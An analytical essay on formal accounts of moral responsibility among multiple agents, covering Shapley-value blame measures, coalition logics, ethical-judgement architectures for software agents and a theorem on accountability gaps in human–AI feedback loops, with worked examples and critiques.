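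For each group *G*, let *v*(*G*) be the lowest possible chance of a crash if the members of *G* do what they actually did and everyone else tries to prevent it:

- *v*(both) = 1, because neither brakes;
- *v*(Vehicle 1) = 0.6, because only Vehicle 2 brakes;
- *v*(Vehicle 2) = 0.2, because only Vehicle 1 brakes;
- *v*(nobody) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because both brake.

Mu and Najib then use the Shapley value to share out the difference between *v*(both) and *v*(nobody):

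- Vehicle 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Vehicle 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The two shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk that the vehicles couldn't have avoided, so nobody is responsible for it. In the three lake cases, this measure gives the same results as Friedenberg and Halpern's.

Vehicle 1 has more responsibility because it was better able to stop. This makes sense if neither vehicle was at fault before reaching the junction. But if Vehicle 2 was hard to stop because its owner had fitted worn tyres, it would be strange to hold it less responsible for that reason. The calculation starts at the junction, so it leaves out any earlier carelessness. To include that carelessness, we would have to add the choice of tyres to the model.

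Mu and Najib also claim that an agent's responsibility never falls when we describe an avoidable outcome more broadly. The fragile lake is a counterexample. If both factories discharge, A's responsibility for its own discharge is 1, but its responsibility for the broader outcome that at least one factory discharged is only 1/2. It seems right that A answers fully for its own waste and shares responsibility for the deaths, so the counterexample doesn't count against the measure.

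To work out how agents would behave if they cared about responsibility, Mu and Najib subtract it from each agent's expected reward:

utility = expected reward − λ × degree of responsibility

The number λ determines how much an agent cares about responsibility. In the paper's example, braking is worth 3 to Vehicle 1 and 1 to Vehicle 2, not braking is worth 2 and 3 respectively, and in a crash they lose 3 and 1. With λ set to 10, the paper reports a Nash equilibrium in which Vehicle 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and Vehicle 2 with probability 0.625.

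These probabilities are not reliable. Mu and Najib calculate them with formulas that make Vehicle 1's responsibility zero whatever the vehicles do, but by their own definition it is 0.64 when neither brakes. If we apply the definition to the payoffs as stated, Vehicle 1 always brakes, because braking gives it a higher payoff and lowers its responsibility. Vehicle 2 then never brakes, because braking would cost it 2 and reduce both the chance of a crash and its responsibility by only 0.08. It would have reason to brake only if λ were above 24. So if one agent is careful, another may have little responsibility left to avoid and may remain careless.

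The effect is more encouraging in the fragile lake. Suppose each factory saves 1 by discharging and cares about the fish only through its responsibility. If B discharges, A can't save the fish, but it can still reduce its own responsibility from 1/2 to 0 by holding back, which is worthwhile if λ is more than 2. If B holds back, A has even more reason to do the same. Both factories therefore hold back, and the fish live. An agent that considered only the difference its act would make would lack this reason to hold back when it expected the other to discharge.

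In the robust lake, caring about responsibility doesn't prevent free-riding. If B holds back, A can discharge without being responsible for harm, because no harm occurs.

Mu and Najib prove that a computer can calculate an agent's degree of responsibility in polynomial space, meaning that the memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The same limit applies to checking statements in their logic about probabilities, rewards and responsibility, and to finding equilibria when the outcome is that something eventually happens or that something never happens.

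The calculation can take a very long time even when its memory use is limited. Mu and Najib's method goes through every group that the other agents could form. With two agents, there are only two such groups, counting the empty one. With 30 agents, there are more than 500 million, and the 1,200 agents on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face would be far too many for this method. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure is much quicker to calculate because it considers one agent's options and leaves out coalitions. Going through every group is also unnecessary when the agents are interchangeable. If the hundred fishermen are alike in every relevant way and their group's degree of blame is 1, each man's Shapley share must be 1/100.

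## What a formal account has to represent

Different measures assign different blame for the same dead fish, partly because each leaves something out. Naumov and Tao's logic, for instance, leaves out what the agents actually did, while Chockler and Halpern's measure leaves out what they would have had to give up to act differently. To compare such models, we need a list of what a complete one would include. The cases so far suggest nine requirements.

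### Nine requirements

A model must be able to treat other people's acts either as fixed circumstances or as options. In the case of Whiff and Poof, the two men with buttons, a model that always holds the other man's act fixed implies that nothing is wrong when neither pushes. If the model instead always treats both acts as open, it implies that Whiff should push even when Poof won't.

A formal account must also represent contributions that make no difference to the outcome. A model that counts only actions that make a difference implies that, when all hundred fishermen overfish, none of them contributes to depleting the fish.

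A formal account has to represent what each agent knew, because otherwise we can't tell whether an agent was deceived or reckless. When both factories discharge into the robust lake, for example, A may have relied on B's promise to hold back, or it may have seen B open its valve.

A formal account also has to represent intentions and shared plans. Without them, a model can't distinguish commuters who jam a lift from accomplices who jam it for a robbery. It also predicts badly, because if a guard turns one accomplice away, another may deliberately take his place.

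Someone who lets a man drown is much more to blame if a rescue would only have got his shoes wet than if it would have killed him. A formal account has to represent how much an agent would sacrifice by acting, or it will assign equal blame in both cases. It also has to represent how hard it is for agents to coordinate. Otherwise, it will assign as much blame for overfishing to fishermen who share no language as to fishermen who could easily have agreed on catch limits.

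The order of moves affects what agents can do. A model that records only the final choices gives factory B the same power over the fragile lake whether or not B sees A hold back first.

To represent omissions, a formal account has to include inaction and some way to identify who should have acted. Suppose your plants die while you are away because a neighbour who had promised to water them didn't. If the account leaves out inaction, nobody is at fault. It also has to include something like the neighbour's promise, or the neighbour is no more at fault than a stranger who had a key. Designers of machines can overlook omissions too. Some researchers think a machine shouldn't act when people disagree about what would be right, but Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, point out that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension. For example, keeping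 self-driving cars off the road means accepting the accidents they could have prevented.

Groups may have obligations or deserve blame. A model that allows only individuals to deserve blame may imply that nobody is responsible when a committee grants a permit that most of its members oppose. But if any set of people can deserve blame, the pedestrians in a freak stampede may count as blameworthy too. A formal account therefore has to represent how a group makes decisions as well as who belongs to it.

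Finally, agents may disagree about what is good. In an example from Murukannaiah and colleagues, Charlie is visually impaired and cares more about safety than privacy when he travels, so his software agent photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with his friends. The strangers in the pictures may care more about privacy. A model with a single scale of value has to use one party's ranking of safety and privacy, and a reader who sees only the result can't tell whose ranking it used.

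The table below compares four approaches. The logics of agency are Tamminga and Hindriks's logic of obligations and the related work on group plans. The coalition logics are those of Naumov and his colleagues, who define blame by the power to prevent an outcome. The causal-model measures are those of Halpern and his colleagues. The last column covers two designs, explained in the next two subsections, for software that makes ethical judgements. "Extension" means an approach can express the requirement only in an enlarged version. Where an approach covers only half of a requirement, the table names that half.

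| Requirement | Logics of agency | Coalition logics | Causal-model measures | Ethical-judgement architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others' acts as circumstances and options | yes | yes | yes | circumstances only |
| Contribution without difference-making | no | no | yes | no |
| What each agent knew | no | extension | yes | yes |
| Intentions and shared plans | plans only | no | intentions only | intentions only |
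| Costs of acting and coordinating | acting only | extension, acting only | yes | no |
| Order of moves | no | extension | yes | no |
| Omissions and who should have acted | omissions only | omissions only | omissions only | yes |
| Groups as bearers of obligation or blame | yes | yes | extension | no |
| Disagreement about what is good | no | no | no | yes |

A "no" applies only to these particular works, and a logician might well be able to add what is missing. Some entries are also debatable. Under Tamminga and Hindriks's logic, each of the hundred fishermen does act wrongly if he gains nothing by overfishing, because holding back could never have made things worse. But this verdict is based on what his act might have done rather than on what it contributed.

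The "yes" entries for groups overstate what the logics can represent, since neither kind can distinguish a ferry company from a crowd. The test for whether a group behaves like one rational agent comes closer, but picnickers running from the rain also pass it.

### Judging by the good and the right

The architectures do best where the other approaches are weakest, because their designers built them for agents that don't share one another's ethics. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) consider software agents that must judge others as well as themselves, because they have to decide which other agents to work with or punish.

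Their model separates a theory of the good from a theory of the right. The theory of the good classifies acts as moral or immoral, using values such as generosity and rules such as "don't lie". The theory of the right determines which acts are acceptable once the agent's desires and abilities are taken into account. Stealing may be immoral, for example, but acceptable for a starving orphan who takes an apple. An agent reaches a judgement in five steps:

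1. It forms beliefs about the situation and identifies its own desires.
2. It works out which acts are possible and which would satisfy a desire.
3. It uses its theory of the good to find out which acts are moral.
4. It tests each act against several ethical principles.
5. It chooses the act that does best on those principles, giving priority to the ones it ranks highest.

The main example adapts Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant. A man is hiding in a house when a killer comes to the door, asks where he is and threatens the householder. The householder wants no trouble with the killer, and his moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie. He can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. He knows three principles:

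- Motive: do a possible act if at least one moral rule or desire supports it.
- Prohibition: avoid an act if at least one moral rule forbids it.
- Double effect: do an act with a bad effect only if the act isn't bad in itself, you intend only the good effect, the bad effect isn't the means to the good one, and you have a serious enough reason.

| | Motive | Prohibition | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
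| Tell the truth | satisfied | not satisfied | satisfied |
| Lie | satisfied | not satisfied | not satisfied |
| Refuse to answer | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

The householder ranks double effect first, prohibition second and motive third. Telling the truth and refusing to answer both satisfy double effect, but only refusing also satisfies prohibition, so he should refuse.

The ranking makes no difference here, because refusing satisfies all three principles. The entries in the table matter more. In one of them, the doctrine of double effect allows someone to tell a killer where his victim is, which is far from obvious. The model doesn't help with this question, because it treats each principle as a function that somebody has already written.

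Cointe and colleagues also wrote a small program about Robin Hood. Robin believes that Paul is the only poor man, and under his rules generosity to the poor is moral. He would like to court Marian and steal from the rich, but by the program's output he should give to Paul. Little John gives to Peter instead. Robin judges this unethical because he believes Peter isn't poor. When he uses Little John's beliefs, that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, he judges the same gift ethical.

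Both verdicts are useful, and they roughly match the objective and subjective senses of "wrong". But the second depends on what Little John believes, not on what he has reason to believe, so it would clear him even if he had never bothered to ask whether Peter was poor. The program also counts any act other than the best one as unethical, so Robin would condemn Little John for simply waiting.

An agent can also judge another agent by that agent's own theory of the good. For example, a patient's software could judge a doctor by the code of medical ethics, which gives doctors duties that other people don't have. The architecture uses such judgments to identify who should have acted.

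The program handles combined acts much less well. In the program, a gift makes the recipient rich and the giver poor. Suppose Little John shares all Robin's beliefs and principles, so that each should give to Paul. If both do, Paul becomes rich but Robin and Little John become poor, leaving two poor men instead of one. The program approves both gifts because it considers one agent's act at a time. In *Collective ethics in multiagent systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier identify issues for further work on the ethics of an agent as a member of an organisation.

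### Collective decisions and whole systems

Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, begin with decisions that several agents make together. They call their framework Caesar, after the Roman leader killed by conspiring senators. His death raises both of their questions, whether the group's decision was ethical and who should answer for it.

A Caesar agent has three layers. Suppose a robot in a care home receives an order to give a patient her medicine earlier than its records specify. The first layer contains the robot's ethical rules, role and degree of autonomy, and checks whether the order is unethical in itself. The second contains settings for security, safety and privacy, and checks whether the sender has the authority to change the patient's routine. The third uses these results and the robot's past dealings with the sender to estimate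 how far to trust the sender. The robot then accepts or refuses the order. A robot with enough autonomy can also stop acting as a subordinate when a superior gives unethical orders.

The layers can conflict. In an emergency, letting a nurse perform a procedure that normally requires a doctor may breach the safety settings, but doing nothing would certainly kill the patient. The second layer detects the breach, and the first has to weigh it against the chance of saving the patient.

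The robot can keep a log of what each layer concluded. If it let an unauthorised visitor into a room, investigators might discover from the log that somebody had tricked it into lowering its security settings. The log helps establish what each agent knew, which the other approaches take as given.

Frasheri and colleagues leave open how agents with conflicting ethical views should reach a decision. Caesar therefore describes what each participant brings to a collective decision, but not what would make it right. Logs from the Roman Senate might show who joined the conspiracy and who had misled whom, but not whether a senator whose blow did no damage shares responsibility for the death.

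Murukannaiah and colleagues propose to treat ethics as a property of a sociotechnical system, which consists of people and organisations, the software that acts for them, and the norms that govern them all. They distinguish principals, who make decisions in the system, from stakeholders, who have an interest in how it works. When a hospital transfers a patient, the doctor and nurse are principals, but the patient is usually only a stakeholder. The angler who lives off the lake is also only a stakeholder. He makes no decisions, so the tables for the two lakes leave him out, although he has the strongest complaint.

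An agent's individual ethical posture is how it responds to the preferences of the people it affects. A systemic posture is how the rules of the whole system treat everyone's preferences. A system could be unfair even if every agent in it were considerate, for instance if its rules always favoured the same people.

The need for a systemic posture is clearest when people value outcomes differently. Suppose Whiff and Poof no longer agree about what their buttons achieve:

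| | Value to Whiff | Value to Poof | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both push | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Neither pushes | 6 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| Only one pushes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A utilitarian who wants the largest total will prefer that both push. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe egalitarianism as minimising the disparity between people. Taken literally, this favours having only one man push, because both then get nothing. An egalitarian who cares about the worse-off person will prefer that neither pushes, since the lower value is then 6 instead of 5. So we can't decide what the pair ought to do until we make the ethical choice of how to combine their values.

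Murukannaiah and colleagues suggest that stakeholders could negotiate the rules of a system, and that designers could test whether the rules favour certain values. Their paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't provide a method for either.

### Whether the requirements can be met together

A single model could meet all nine requirements. We could start with a causal model that has a variable for each agent's choice and use its equations to record who sees what before choosing. We could then add each agent's beliefs, plans, burdens and values, what others could expect of each agent, and the procedures by which groups decide. Filling in such a model would be laborious, and calculating with it might be impossibly slow, but the requirements are consistent with one another.

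Contradictions appear when we add principles for drawing verdicts from the description. The claims about culprits, power and teamwork conflicted in this way. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a theorem about a similar conflict in groups of people and AI systems.

The theorem concerns groups in which people and programs influence one another in a loop. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, a doctor reviews the recommended treatment, and her updates go back to the diagnostic program. For each program, they multiply two measures of autonomy: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *L* be the lowest product for any program in such a loop, and let *c* be the number of agents in the smallest loop that contains both people and programs.

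They then divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. Let *r*ᵢ be agent *i*'s share, and let *k*ᵢ be the probability of the outcome given what *i* did and knew. They require four things:

- Attributability: *r*ᵢ is above zero only if *i*'s act affected the chance of the outcome.
- Foreseeability: *r*ᵢ ≤ *k*ᵢ.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

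The theorem also depends on three technical assumptions. The first is that each program's behaviour is a mixture of a policy aligned with what people want and a policy of its own. The second is that an agent has some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if its act affects that outcome. The third is that the feedback around each loop settles into a single stable pattern.

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that if *L* > 1 − 1/*c*, no division of responsibility meets all four requirements. They call 1 − 1/*c* the Accountability Horizon. Their proof runs as follows:

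1. Some outcome depends only on the agents in the smallest loop, so by Attributability nobody else has a share.
2. Each agent in the loop depends on a program whose behaviour it can't fully predict, so *k*ᵢ is at most 1 − *L*.
3. By Foreseeability, each share is at most 1 − *L*, so the shares add up to at most *c*(1 − *L*).
4. If *L* > 1 − 1/*c*, this total is less than 1, which contradicts Completeness.

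With three agents and *L* = 0.7, for example, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In the medical example, *L* is 0.175, below the horizon of about 0.667, so the theorem doesn't apply. The contradiction doesn't depend on non-vacuity.

The second step of the proof is doubtful, because it turns a limit on information into a limit on probability. A manager who knows nothing about what the programs will do can still be nearly certain of an outcome that is likely anyway. If the fish die on 99 days out of 100 whatever she learns about the programs, her information is useless, but *k* for her is about 0.99. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's prior probability, but the final limit omits it.

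The four requirements can also conflict without any AI. Suppose the man who fires a rifle through a hedge knows that he has a 10% chance of hitting somebody, and he hits somebody. Nobody else affected the outcome, so Completeness gives him a share of 1, but Foreseeability allows him at most 0.1. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that an acceptable division always exists below the horizon, but their argument assumes that the agents' probabilities add up to at least 1, and here the total is 0.1.

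This example suggests that Foreseeability is the requirement to give up. A person who knowingly takes a 10% risk with someone's life can be fully responsible for the result. He must have been able to foresee the risk, but its size doesn't set an upper limit on his share of responsibility.

Completeness is also open to doubt, because it excludes tragedies for which nobody is responsible and treats responsibility as a fixed amount, although two murderers can each be fully to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider requiring only that the shares add up to at least some number γ below 1, which raises the horizon to 1 − γ/*c* but doesn't remove it. They accept that the contradiction disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, an idea they associate with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. They also suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions.

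Someone could instead reject the technical assumptions, for example because the feedback between trading programs might never settle down. Designers can also avoid the theorem by removing the loop, so that people review a program's output but the program doesn't adapt to their responses. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, just making the programs more transparent doesn't avoid the theorem unless it lowers the programs' autonomy. But by their measure, autonomy falls whenever a supervisor can infer more about a program's beliefs, so this conclusion is partly a matter of definition.

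The theorem concerns only one way of understanding accountability, and accountability may not come in shares at all. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, describe it as a relationship in which one party explains its conduct to another, who can question the explanation, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. A hospital can owe a patient's family an explanation even if nobody can calculate its share of responsibility for her death. Cranefield and Oren also cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability.

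Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem appears in a preprint and hasn't yet passed peer review. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested it on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions, but the tests used the paper's own formulas and so couldn't reveal a mistake in deriving them. They acknowledge that the tests show only that the model is internally consistent, not that it fits real systems.

### The objection to formalisation

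These difficulties may suggest that a formal model can't capture ethical concern. A rule that seems safe can fail in a case nobody had considered. Frasheri and colleagues use "hit that person with a chair" as an example of an order a robot should refuse, but add that obeying it could be acceptable if the person were an intruder trying to harm someone. We can add this exception to the rule, but only because we have already judged the case without the rule.

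People also make many of the moral judgments when they build the model, before any calculation. Whether a self-driving car strictly harmed its owner by steering into a fence depended on which options we gave it. A programmer who doesn't notice that a decision affects somebody will leave that person out of the model, and the calculation won't correct the omission.

Even when a program is explicit, the ethical theory behind it may be unclear. Tolmeijer and colleagues had two philosophers and a computer scientist classify the ethical theories behind 48 machines described in 49 papers. After several rounds of discussion, they still couldn't agree about four of the papers.

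These are good reasons not to leave moral decisions to a formula, but weaker reasons not to build models, because a model can expose a conflict without settling it. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that some researchers try to program ethical theories partly to understand them better. Robin Hood's two verdicts on Little John, for instance, show that the disagreement is about who is poor, not about generosity.

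The four requirements for accountability are useful in the same way. Many people would accept both that nobody should bear more responsibility than they could foresee and that someone must answer fully for every injury. Writing these principles as *r*ᵢ ≤ *k*ᵢ and shares that add up to 1 shows that they conflict even over a single careless rifle shot, though they seem compatible in ordinary language. The algebra doesn't determine which principle to give up, so we have to return to the example and judge the man who fired.
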